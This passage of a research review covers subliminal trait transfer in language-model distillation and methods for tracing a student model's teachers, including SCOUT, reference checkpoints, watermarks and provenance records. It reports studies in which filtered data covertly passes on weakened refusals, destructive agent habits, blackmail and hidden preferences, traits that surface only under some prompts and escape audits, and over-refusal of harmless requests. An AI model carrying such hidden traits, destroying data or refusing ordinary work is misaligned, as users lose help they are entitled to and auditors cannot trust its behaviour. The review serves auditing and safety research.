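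Nief and colleagues also found, more importantly for an auditor, that a trait may appear only when the test uses the system prompt the student saw in training. One student trained under Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under that prompt but in only 13 per cent under an empty one; the original model mentioned them in 9 per cent. Another student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned them in 98 per cent of its answers under that prompt and 1 per cent under Qwen's. An auditor who tests under only one prompt could easily conclude that no trait had passed to the student.

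### Ordinary language and unrelated models

Text in ordinary language can carry traits further than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had teachers that favoured a particular person, country or religion answer everyday instructions, then removed answers that mentioned it. Students from other model families still acquired the preference. After training on answers by Gemma 3, a Llama 3.1 student named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 74 per cent of tests and a Qwen3 student did so in 96 per cent. Students trained on a neutral teacher's answers never named him. The effect was much weaker in a Gemma 4 student, which named Reagan in only 6 per cent of tests, although its teacher came from the same developer.

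A shared starting model can't explain this, so the text probably carries some meaning that is spread too thinly to see in a single answer. Jürß and Liò (2026) found direct evidence of this in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*. They embedded every answer in a dataset, subtracted the embedding of a neutral model's answer to the same prompt, averaged the differences, and looked for the topics closest to that average. When the neutral answers came from an unbiased version of the same teacher, a topic related to the bias appeared among the closest 20 for 97 per cent of the biases present, with a false alarm rate of 7 per cent. When the teacher was unknown and the neutral answers came from other models, the detection rate was 57 per cent and the false alarm rate was 11 per cent.

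The same bias also showed up in different words depending on the teacher. When the bias was a preference for the United Kingdom, one version of the analysis linked GPT-4.1's answers with words such as "telly" and "bloke", and Qwen3's with "Enjoy" and "Celebrate". A search for British slang would have found only GPT-4.1's bias. Each dataset in the study came entirely from a single biased teacher, so the signal would presumably be harder to find in a mixture like Olmo 3's.

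The date confusion and blackmail behaviors in Google DeepMind's work passed between models with different starting weights, so they look more like this kind of transfer than like the owl experiment.

Data can carry a trait that none of its writers had. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with existing preference pairs. They give a model a prompt that describes a trait and keep the pairs where the prompt strengthens the model's preference for the chosen answer. Training a student on these pairs gives it the trait. The method can also work on students from other model families, although Jürß and Liò describe that transfer as weak. A complete list of who wrote each answer would not reveal the trait's source, because the trait came from the model that selected the pairs.

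### Recovering the teacher's instructions

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that number data contains more evidence than readers can see. Suppose a teacher wrote the data under a system prompt s*, and an investigator tries out other prompts s on the same original model to see how well each one predicts the data. With plenty of data, the average loss is

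loss(s) = constant + KL( model with s* ‖ model with s )

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two prompts give the same probabilities for every answer. The teacher's prompt therefore predicts the data best, and under mild conditions no other prompt predicts it equally well.

Searching all possible prompts is impossible, so Hu and colleagues approximate the search. They first train vectors that stand in for the words of a prompt. They then ask the model to put those vectors into words, and build up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt contained the name of the teacher's favourite animal. Seven of the eight existing methods they tried never recovered the name, and the other recovered it 7 times.

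The method also recovered traits from datasets that had not passed them on to a student. Finding a trait in a dataset therefore does not show that the student learned it there, and an auditor still has to test the student. The search uses the teacher's underlying model, which an auditor may not have when the data came from another company.

### Ten generations of owls

If a model can pass on a preference for owls through number sequences, its student might pass the preference on again in the same way. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the step ten times. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 90 examples of answers that named owls, the only fine-tuning data in the chain that mentioned them. This teacher generated 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter removed any that contained letters. They trained a fresh copy of the original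 Qwen model on the remaining continuations, then used the numbers it generated to train the next fresh copy.

The researchers tested every generation on 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also used a probe to measure how far each model's activations had moved from the original model's along the direction in which owl training had moved the teachers. For each chain of models, they built this direction from the teachers of the other two chains.

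| | Teacher | First student | Tenth student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe score, relative to the teacher | 100% | about 75% | 57.5% |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the control rate is close to zero and retention is a student's rate divided by the teacher's. The tenth student kept 21 per cent of the teacher's trait. Most of the loss came in the first step, which kept 56 per cent. The nine later steps together kept 38 per cent (21.1/55.6), or about 90 per cent per step. If every step had kept only 56 per cent, 0.3 per cent would have been left after ten. The first step differs from the others in that the teacher learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers. The experiment can't show whether the trait would eventually disappear or level off.

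These figures come from a chain of students, in which each generation started from the same base model and learned the trait afresh from the numbers its predecessor generated. When a single student goes through SFT, DPO and RL, the same weights carry the trait forward, and each stage's data may strengthen it, erode it or leave it unchanged. A retention of 90 per cent per generation therefore can't be used to estimate how much of an SFT trait survives DPO. The figure still matters for tracing data, because the model that learned about owls could be ten models back, with no mention of owls in any dataset since.

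The three chains are also not typical. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their seeds, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. But the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent, because some teachers kept writing words. They chose two of the three chains because many of the teachers' sequences passed the filter. In another chain, whose teacher wrote mostly text, hardly any data reached the first student and the trait disappeared. Cloud and colleagues avoided such differences by training every student on 10,000 examples after filtering out 23 to 38 per cent of the data.

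Vo and colleagues tested the models with an empty system prompt. The tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, while the first teachers mentioned them in 75 to 87 per cent of theirs. The students' probe scores were still positive for every question, at a little over a quarter of the teachers' level. A positive probe score is weak evidence on its own, so the researchers took the difference in activations between each tenth-generation student and the original model, and added it to the original model. With an empty system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a student from a neutral chain, the original model never mentioned owls.

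The students therefore still had the trait, although their behaviour under that prompt showed no sign of it. In any study, a retention of zero may mean that later training either removed the trait or changed the conditions under which it appears. The probe does not solve this problem in general, because Vo and colleagues needed the original teachers to build it and already knew they were looking for owls.

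### A judge's scores

In RL the student writes its own training text, so there may be no teacher-written text to examine. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge can pass on a trait through its scores alone. The students were Llama and Qwen models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's original model that favoured one animal, and each list's score was the probability the judge assigned to it. Every student had a partner that started from the same weights but trained with a judge that favoured a different animal, so comparing the two cancelled out changes that any judge would have caused.

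A judge's trait can reach the student only through the ranking of the student's attempts at one prompt. To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's liking for an animal in proportion to

the average, over attempts, of (standardised score × k)

Here k is how much the student's liking for the animal rises when training makes that attempt more likely. The trait passes to the student if the judge happens to favour attempts with a positive k. Kim and Choi found that judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. For number lists, the size of the numbers mattered.

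Of 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animals, 17 showed clear transfer and two failed a basic check. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and the students' choices often did not change. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed between the two judges, which is good evidence that it came through the scores. They detected no transfer from judges of the other model family. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers did affect some students' answers.

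The judge for Olmo 3's chat answers came from another model family and gave a single score between 0 and 1, so its scores probably did little to pass its traits to the student. This kind of transfer may matter more when a developer uses a model to judge its own later versions. Reading the rollouts would not reveal it, because the student wrote them all and each may look harmless. An investigator would need the scores, or a second run with a different judge.

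### The optimiser's memory

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, so when the data changes, the average still contains gradients from the old data. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) shows that this average can carry a trait into later training.

Xu trained one copy of a small Qwen model on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and another on numbers from a neutral one. Xu then copied only the running average from the first run into the second. This did not immediately change the second model's weights or answers, but as the model trained on more data unrelated to owls, its weights and activations began to differ from those of an untouched copy. Copying both the weights and the average was enough to reproduce the first run's final behaviour.

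The effect of the owl data also depended on the later training data. Xu continued training along three specially designed routes and compared each model with a neutral one on the same route. The owl data changed the log-odds of naming owls over a reference answer by +0.658 on one route, nearly doubling the odds, by +0.008 on another, and by −0.658 on the third, nearly halving them. Across 42 ordinary routes, the average effect was positive on 29 and negative on 13.

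An auditor who compares checkpoints could miss this, because the trait may not be visible when the owl data ends. Reproducing the later training also requires the optimiser's state, not just the saved weights. In practice, that state carries the influence of the owl data only briefly. With a common setting, a gradient's contribution to the optimiser's running average falls to about 8 per cent of its original size after 24 steps, and a developer who resets the optimiser between stages erases it at once. But changes already made to the weights remain, and later data can still determine whether they strengthen or weaken a trait.

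### Related and competing traits

A student may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how training on their unrelated outputs changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. A teacher whose assigned favourite was emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 75 per cent of cases, and an answer from the same group, such as a similar colour, did so in 56 per cent.

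The teacher's favourite came first in only a quarter of cases, but this is well above the one in 30 expected if transfer were random. Still, an auditor who finds a student that prefers green should not look only for teachers that prefer green. Measuring a whole family of related traits would be safer.

Early in training, related answers tended to rise together, and the differences between them grew later. Zhao and Zhong also gave some teachers several traits at once. Opposed traits could make the transfer more specific, as if the second trait cancelled what the two had in common. The effect of one trait depends on the teacher's other traits, so experiments with one trait at a time may not predict what a real teacher, which has many, will pass on.

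### Weakened refusals and unsafe agents

Favourite animals are convenient to study but matter little. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied the loss of refusals. They weakened a teacher's refusals by adjusting its activations, had it answer only harmless prompts, and trained a student with the same starting weights on the answers. Their transfer ratio compares the student's increase in unsafe answers with the teacher's:

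ratio = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

In the strongest case, a weakened Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 4 per cent normally. Its student did so for 60 per cent and the control for 6 per cent, so the student's increase of 54 percentage points was 0.61 of the teacher's 88. Llama 2 was more resistant. Its student gave unsafe answers to only 5 per cent of requests when the teacher did so for 45 per cent, but to 25 per cent when the teacher reached 94 per cent. The students' training data contained no answers to harmful prompts, which is where a developer trying to explain lost refusals would naturally look, as Goodfire did for OLMo 2.

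In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which carry out tasks with tools. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to delete files and accounts readily, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as listing files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

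Part of this increase came from the format of the teachers' plans, not from the destructive teacher's habit. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, reached 6.9 per cent. The teachers' plans were short and named one action immediately, so their students learned to act without checking first. Dang and colleagues therefore also ran a test in which agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. In that test, the student of the destructive teacher destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 11.2 per cent for the control and 6.4 per cent for the original model. Without the control, an auditor would have attributed some of the format's effect to the teacher's habit.

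The results varied widely between seeds. In the first test, three versions of the student chose a destructive action first in 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent of trials. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the original Qwen model, but one of its three versions scored well below the original. The evidence for transfer between model families is therefore much weaker here.

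A judge model checked the filtered plans for any hint of destruction and removed only 1 of 1,200, and the student still picked up the habit as strongly as before. The remaining plans favoured slightly safer actions than the control's. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the habit, but one possible explanation is the filter itself. It removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the destructive teacher's plans and less than 1 per cent of the control teachers', so some prompts disappeared entirely from the student's training data. The student may have learned something from which prompts were missing. To check this, an investigator would need to know what the filter removed as well as what it kept.

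## Identifying a teacher from the finished student

Most of the methods so far need the training data, intermediate checkpoints or new training runs. An outside auditor may have only the released student and a list of candidate teachers. The auditor can give the student and the candidates the same prompts and compare their answers, but simple measures of resemblance work badly.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on answers from five candidate teachers. Picking the teacher whose texts were most similar to the student's barely beat guessing. Picking by how probable each teacher found the student's text was also unreliable, even though models usually assign high probability to their own text. Gemma, for example, assigned unusually low probabilities to its student's summaries.

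Sentence structure was more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "calculate the total number" became verb, determiner, adjective, noun. They took the 50 most common sequences of four tags, recorded which ones occurred in each teacher's answers, and fitted a simple classifier to predict the teacher. On the students' answers, the classifier was right roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Classifiers that used the words themselves did slightly worse on most of the datasets. The students had evidently picked up some of their teachers' sentence patterns, but the accuracy is too low to settle a dispute about any particular model.

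### Comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint

Some text is easy for any model to predict, so a student may assign high probability to answers from a model that never taught it. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier checkpoint of the student, called the reference:

1. Collect some prompts, which need not be the ones used in training.
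2. Have every candidate teacher answer them.
3. Measure how badly the student and the reference each predict every answer, as an average loss per token.
4. Score each candidate by how much the loss fell between the reference and the student.

score = loss of the reference − loss of the student

Suppose candidate A's answers have a loss of 0.9 under the reference and 0.8 under the student, while candidate B's have 1.5 and 1.1. B is the more likely teacher because the loss on its answers fell four times as much during training, even though the student still predicts A's answers better. The auditor needs token probabilities from the student and the reference, but only text from the candidates.

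The researchers tested the method on 19 students they had trained themselves, with four candidate teachers for each, and identified the teacher almost perfectly. Using the same loss without the reference gave the wrong teacher for every student of Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B. In a separate run with one small student model, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also correctly identified DeepSeek R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models that other developers had trained on R1's answers.

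The reference model has to resemble the student. The method failed completely for GPT-OSS answers when the reference was a small Llama base model but the student had started from the instruction-tuned version. Special instructions to the teacher also make it harder to identify. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a template that changed its style, the method identified it for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's own answers raised this to three.

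Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so an auditor may be unable to test them properly.

### Working from answers alone

An auditor often has neither an earlier checkpoint nor token probabilities. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a method for this situation called SCOUT, which also starts from parts of speech but builds one profile for each candidate:

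1. Tag the first 2,000 characters of every answer and count all sequences of three, four and five tags.
2. Average each candidate's counts over all the prompts to get its profile.
3. Discard the 15 per cent of sequences whose frequency varies least between candidates.
4. Measure the distance from each of the student's answers to each profile, as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
5. Compare that distance with how far the other candidates' answers are from the same profile.

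The last step corrects for candidates whose style is close to everyone's:

calibrated score = average of (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

Suppose the student is 0.40 from A's profile and 0.45 from B's. The other candidates average 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B, each with a spread of 0.05. This gives scores of −0.4 for A and −3 for B. The student is slightly closer to A, but the other candidates are about as close to A on average, whereas the student is unusually close to B. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score, or abstains if the second-lowest score is too close to it.

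The habits behind the profiles are often easy to see. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B writes numbered step headings, Qwen3 8B keeps writing "let me", and GPT-OSS 120B drops subjects and articles, as in "Need third".

### Twelve descendants of DeepSeek R1

Developers often train a student further after it has learned from a teacher, which could erase the teacher's style. Jang and colleagues tested this on two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers and on twelve public models that other groups had developed from those two. Ten of the twelve had gone through RL or self-play without new R1 answers, and the other two had trained on more R1 answers. Each method had ten candidates and four sets of 200 prompts. The table shows how many of the twelve descendants each method traced to R1.

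| Method | Mathematics: OpenMathInstruct | Mathematics: s1 | Conversation: OASST1 | Conversation: Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Checkpoint method, with the original base model as reference | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Checkpoint method, with the model already trained on R1's answers as reference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
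| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows how much the checkpoint method depends on its reference. If the reference has already learned from R1, most of R1's effect cancels and the score mainly reflects later training. An auditor could easily make this mistake by using the most recent public ancestor as the reference.

It is less clear why the checkpoint method failed on conversation even with the right reference. The original base models were built for mathematics, so training may have made every candidate's conversational answers so much easier to predict that the differences between them no longer showed which candidate was the teacher.

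SCOUT scored 12 out of 12, but the tests are far from independent because all the descendants come from two parents and have the same teacher, R1. A method that was merely biased towards R1 would get the same score. The main evidence against such a bias is that SCOUT did not pick R1 for either of the two original base models.

The conversation results also depend on how many common tag sequences SCOUT discards. When it discarded 10 or 15 per cent, it traced all twelve models to R1 on both OASST1 and Dolly. When it discarded none, it traced only one on OASST1 and three on Dolly, and at 25 per cent it again traced only one on OASST1. On mathematics, it traced all twelve at every setting. Jang and colleagues used 15 per cent in all their main experiments, and it also worked well on other groups of students, but an auditor with different candidates would need to check that it works for them.

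### How later training changes the signature

Jang and colleagues also followed 13 public models through their training stages. At each checkpoint, they measured how much closer the model was to a known teacher than to the other candidates, and compared that gap with the base model's. The gap rose after SFT in all 13 cases. It stayed above the base model's level at all 21 later checkpoints, through preference optimisation and RL, on both sets of mathematics prompts, though it sometimes shrank. Among the twelve R1 descendants, it was larger than in the parent for seven on one set of prompts and only three on the other.

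One likely reason for this persistence is that in RL the student writes its own answers, and a reward for correct mathematics does little to change its phrasing. A second round of SFT on another teacher's answers, by contrast, trains the new phrasing directly. The researchers continued SFT on 18 students of known teachers, using answers from each of two other teachers, which gave 36 runs of 800 answers each. SCOUT picked the second teacher in 16 runs after 40 answers and in all 36 after 200. When the students instead continued with more answers from their first teacher, SCOUT's pick never changed.

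To check whether the first teacher's signature was still present beneath the second's, the researchers repeated the experiment with 18 runs of 1,000 answers and removed the second teacher from the list of candidates. SCOUT identified the first teacher in every run after 20 answers but in only 6 of 18 at the end, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. The checkpoint method also shifted, picking the second teacher in 14 of the 18 runs.

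Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on data from several teachers in succession, because its SFT started from the Olmo 3 Think checkpoint. A test of its outputs would probably identify GPT-4.1, its main SFT teacher, but not the two earlier teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

No improvement in the method can fully remove this limit. Suppose that two training histories are equally likely and an auditor has to tell them apart from the student's answers. Jang and colleagues show that

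average accuracy ≤ (1 + D) / 2

where D is the total variation distance between the sets of answers the two histories would produce. It is 0 if both produce every possible set of answers equally often, and 1 if the two never produce the same set. At a D of 0.2, no auditor can do better than 60 per cent. More prompts can raise D if the histories left any difference in behaviour, but if they left none, the auditor can only guess. SCOUT's failure to find the first teacher doesn't mean that the student had reached this point, because a better test might still find a trace.

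### Missing, related and multiple teachers

The auditor has to supply the list of candidate teachers, and a method that must pick one will name a wrong one if the real teacher is missing. Jang and colleagues tested whether SCOUT could abstain by running it on 19 mathematics students and 19 conversation students, with the real teacher on the list and then without it. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 mathematics students and 15 conversation students, and never accepted a wrong teacher when the right one was missing. Its threshold for accepting a candidate was less reliable for unfamiliar teachers. When the researchers set the threshold without any students of the teacher in question, correct decisions to accept or abstain on the mathematics students fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76.

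Rawat and colleagues' method was less reliable with unfamiliar teachers. It produced no false positives when they had set its threshold using other students of the same teachers, but wrongly identified a model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases when they had not. It also detected only one of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, whose signal was much fainter than those of the two reasoning models. Where records exist of which models produced which datasets, they could provide a better list of candidate teachers.

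Identifying the teacher is also harder when the candidates are related. Jang and colleagues took seven models trained on R1's answers and, when testing each one, added the other six to the list of candidates. SCOUT then correctly identified R1 for only one of the seven, down from all seven. Each student's style was evidence of a connection to R1, but R1's other students wrote in much the same way. The checkpoint method still identified R1 in six of the seven cases, so an earlier checkpoint is especially valuable when the candidates are related. An auditor with only text should treat a match among related candidates as evidence for a family of models.

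The leading models may themselves be related as teacher and student. Rawat and colleagues applied their method to QwQ-32B, using its November 2024 preview as the reference, and R1 ranked as the most likely teacher. The dates allow this, since R1 appeared in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March. For R1, the top candidates included o1 and the QwQ preview. R1 also predicted o1's text much better when the text kept o1's unusual special characters than when the researchers replaced them with plain codes. They had found the same pattern in students trained on o1's answers.

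R1 and the QwQ preview scored highest as candidate teachers for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. All three could resemble o1, whose full reasoning was not available for the test, so the scores don't show that OpenAI trained on answers from R1 or QwQ. The only earlier OpenAI model available as a reference was GPT-2 XL, which is too different to be reliable. Rawat and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

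These connections also affect how to interpret the Olmo 3 results. Jang and colleagues found that Olmo 3 became closer to R1 on mathematics problems after SFT. But its main mathematics teacher at that stage was QwQ-32B, which was not among the candidates, although the QwQ preview was. Olmo's R1-like style in mathematics could therefore have carried over from R1's chat answers or come from QwQ-32B, which may have learned it from R1.

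When a student has several teachers, naming only one leaves out the rest, but scoring each teacher separately can reveal more than one. Dream-7B, which fills in its text in several passes instead of writing from left to right, learned from answers by both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its closeness to each rose after that training and stayed above the base model's level in four later versions. The scores don't measure how much each teacher contributed. If one model writes an answer and another rewrites it, it is also unclear which should count as the teacher, and Rawat and colleagues leave open which of the two their method would pick.

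### Tracing individual sentences

A student may follow its teacher in one sentence and its own earlier habits in the next. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) separate the two by having the trained student answer new questions and measuring each sentence's probability under the teacher, the original student before it trained on the teacher's answers, and the trained student. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences don't score lower just for being long.

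| Type of sentence | Pattern of probabilities |
|---|---|
| Shared | All three models give it nearly the same probability |
| Teacher | The teacher gives it a clearly higher probability than the original student |
| Student | The original student gives it a clearly higher probability than the teacher |
| Boosted | The teacher and the original student roughly agree, but the trained student differs, usually by giving it a higher probability |

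For example, if a sentence has a probability of 0.6 under the teacher, 0.2 under the original student and 0.7 under the trained student, it is a teacher sentence. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.7, it is a boosted sentence, because both models could already produce it and training made it more likely.

Liu and colleagues applied this to three public models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, teacher and boosted sentences made up more than 70 per cent of sentences. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the student analysed the question and planned its approach. In the two models trained on R1's answers, teacher sentences were also more common in correct answers, while boosted sentences were more common in incorrect ones. Training on a teacher had therefore strengthened some of the student's own habits, some of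 which were not useful.

The distinction between teacher and boosted sentences resembles the one between teaching a trait and eliciting it. If a student started to refuse harmless requests after SFT, an auditor could test whether the student before SFT already gave those refusals a probability similar to the teacher's. But these experiments covered only reasoning problems, and the answer may depend on how the auditor sets the thresholds between sentence types.

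The method also lets an auditor explain a sentence only in terms of the teacher they chose. A sentence that is more probable under R1 than under the original student may be just as probable under QwQ-32B. One of the three models had several teachers, so Liu and colleagues had to repeat the analysis with each one. The auditor also needs probabilities from the teacher, which rules out many closed models.

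### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can make a teacher's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a common scheme. At each step of generation, the key and the preceding tokens determine a "green list" of tokens, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose from it. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 green tokens, and the chance of finding 560 or more is less than one in 10,000.

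Other watermarks leave each token's overall probability unchanged. In the basic scheme behind Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, the key and the preceding tokens give every possible next token a number R between 0 and 1 that looks random. If p is the probability the model gives the token, the scheme picks the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p)

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.8 and an R of 0.5, and another has a probability of 0.2 and an R of 0.9. Their values are 0.42 and 0.59, so the less likely token is chosen. Over many keys, each token is still chosen exactly in proportion to its probability. Someone with the key can recompute R and see that the chosen tokens have unusually high values. The pattern is weak where the model is nearly certain of the next token, because the key then has little influence on the choice.

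A student trained on watermarked text picks up part of the watermark's pattern. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that fine-tuning on such text leaves traces the watermark's owner can detect with high confidence, while training on unmarked text is hard to detect in realistic conditions. The traces are easiest to find when the student repeats the token sequences that set the pattern, so the test works less well on other output.

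Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, found a way to detect the traces without such repetition. They calculate how the weights of a small separate model would have to change to make the student's answers more likely. They do the same for fresh teacher text marked with the real key and with many decoy keys, and remove the directions of change that answers from unmarked models have in common. If the student learned from the marked text, the change for its answers should match the real key better than the decoys:

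p-value = (1 + number of decoy keys that match at least as well) / (number of decoy keys + 1)

With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. In tests on 1,200 students trained on mathematical reasoning, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the method detected 79 per cent of students when the pattern depended on one preceding token and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The older test detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively.

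The method still detected the watermark after RL and after the student's weights were compressed. Further training on unmarked data weakened detection from the student's answers, but someone with access to the weights could still find the watermark. SCOUT's signature was similarly robust to RL and vulnerable to later SFT.

A watermark could also help where the student writes all the training text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. *MarkTune* (2025) builds the watermark into the teacher's weights. After a fresh copy of Llama 2 7B was trained to match a marked copy's probabilities on ordinary web text, the detection rate was 91.6 per cent for the student and 98.2 per cent for the teacher. If each specialist in a method like Solar Open 2's had its own watermark key, the developer might be able to test the finished student for each key. The MarkTune experiment used one teacher and text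 written by people, so this remains to be tried.

Watermarks make related teachers easier to tell apart, because two models that write alike can still have different keys. But the developer has to add the mark before releasing the text, and an outside auditor usually needs the key owner's help to look for it. Chang and colleagues say that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. Data that other developers collected before then would not contain this mark.

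### From style to disposition

All these methods identify whose text or probabilities shaped the student. They do not establish whether the student kept that teacher's values or refusals, and there is good evidence that style and disposition do not always transfer together.

For example, Jang and colleagues found that after SFT, DPO and RL, OLMo 2 7B was still closer to GPT-4o's style than its base model was. This similarity in sentence patterns survived DPO, although Goodfire found that the model lost some of its refusals at that stage.

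Google DeepMind's replacement experiments also suggest that identifying a student's main teacher doesn't show which of the teacher's dispositions the student has. One student lost its date confusion when Olmo's answers replaced Gemini's on 734 prompts. Almost 93 per cent of its training answers still came from Gemini, so a test like SCOUT would very likely have identified Gemini as the teacher. An auditor who then assumed that the student was confused about the date would have been wrong.

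A student can also pick up a teacher's trait without showing the teacher's style. Students have picked up a teacher's preferences from number sequences, and Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, passed on some coding ability through single-word answers to unrelated questions. A single word has no sentence structure for SCOUT to count. In both cases the teacher and student started from the same model, so a shared starting model is a reason to test for the teacher's traits even when the student's style doesn't match the teacher's.

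There is some reason to expect a student trained on long answers to pick up its teacher's style and disposition together more often than not, because both come from the same text. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the students' rates of date confusion and blackmail rose and fell with their teachers'. But nobody has measured how well the strength of a teacher's stylistic signature predicts how much of its disposition remains. That would require training students from several teachers with different refusal rates, then testing both style and refusals after each later stage. If the refusal rates converged while the signatures stayed distinct, the signatures would not predict refusals.

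For now, an auditor can use a signature to decide which teachers to investigate. If SCOUT points to R1 and the student refuses too many harmless requests, the auditor can give R1 the same requests. If R1 also refuses them, it is a plausible source, and a developer with the training prompts can test this by replacing R1's answers in the training data. If R1 answers them, the refusals more likely came from another teacher, a judge or an earlier stage, although some students have become either more or less cautious than their teachers.

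## Records of which model generated which data, and investigations that used them

A developer who recorded the source of every training example can look up which teachers contributed to a student, while tests on the finished student can at best suggest which teachers to investigate. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, quotes a definition of data provenance as "a record that describes the origins and processing of data". It also warns that training on another model's output adds a second layer of uncertainty, because perhaps only the teacher's developer knows what the teacher was trained on. A good record of the student's data shows which teacher wrote which examples, but not what those teachers were trained on. It also can't prove that a teacher caused a trait, though most of the experiments that could prove this require such a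 record.

### What a record has to hold

Suppose a student refuses to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and its developer finds a refusal to answer the same question in the SFT data. The table gives a complete record for that example, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry | What it lets the developer test |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model and version | Teacher A, version of 14 March 2026 | Remove or replace everything this teacher wrote; check whether it shares a starting checkpoint with the student |
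| System prompt | "Be careful. Avoid advice that could lead to injury." | Ask the teacher again without the instruction |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.8, four attempts | Repeat the generation and measure how often the teacher refuses |
| Source prompt | No. 20417, "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", from a public dataset | Have another teacher answer the same prompt; find related prompts in other stages |
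| Accepted output | A refusal | Estimate the example's influence |
| Judge | Judge J, version 3, score 0.91 | Have another judge score the same four answers |
| Filter | Keep the best answer if it scores at least 0.5 | Rebuild the dataset with a different rule |
| Rejected outputs | Three sets of ordinary instructions, scoring 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66 | Separate the teacher's habits from the judge's; train on a rejected answer instead |
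| Stage | SFT | Skip the stage, or test the model before and after it |
| Order of use | Steps 1,840 and 4,310 | Restart training from the last checkpoint before the example |

The record changes the likely explanation. Teacher A gave ordinary instructions in three of its four attempts, and the refusal entered the data because judge J preferred it. Selection of this kind can greatly exaggerate a teacher's habit. If a teacher refuses a harmless request one time in ten, and the judge always prefers a refusal when there is one, then with four attempts

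share of refusals in the data = 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 per cent

An investigator who saw only the accepted answers would conclude that the teacher refuses a third of such requests. Replacing the teacher might still help, but replacing the judge would fix the problem more directly.

The system prompt is another possible source. To test this, the developer can ask teacher A the same question without the warning about injuries, which takes a few model calls and no training. The test works only if the same version of the teacher is still available. Providers update the models behind their product names and withdraw old versions, so a developer should also keep the outputs, including the rejected ones.

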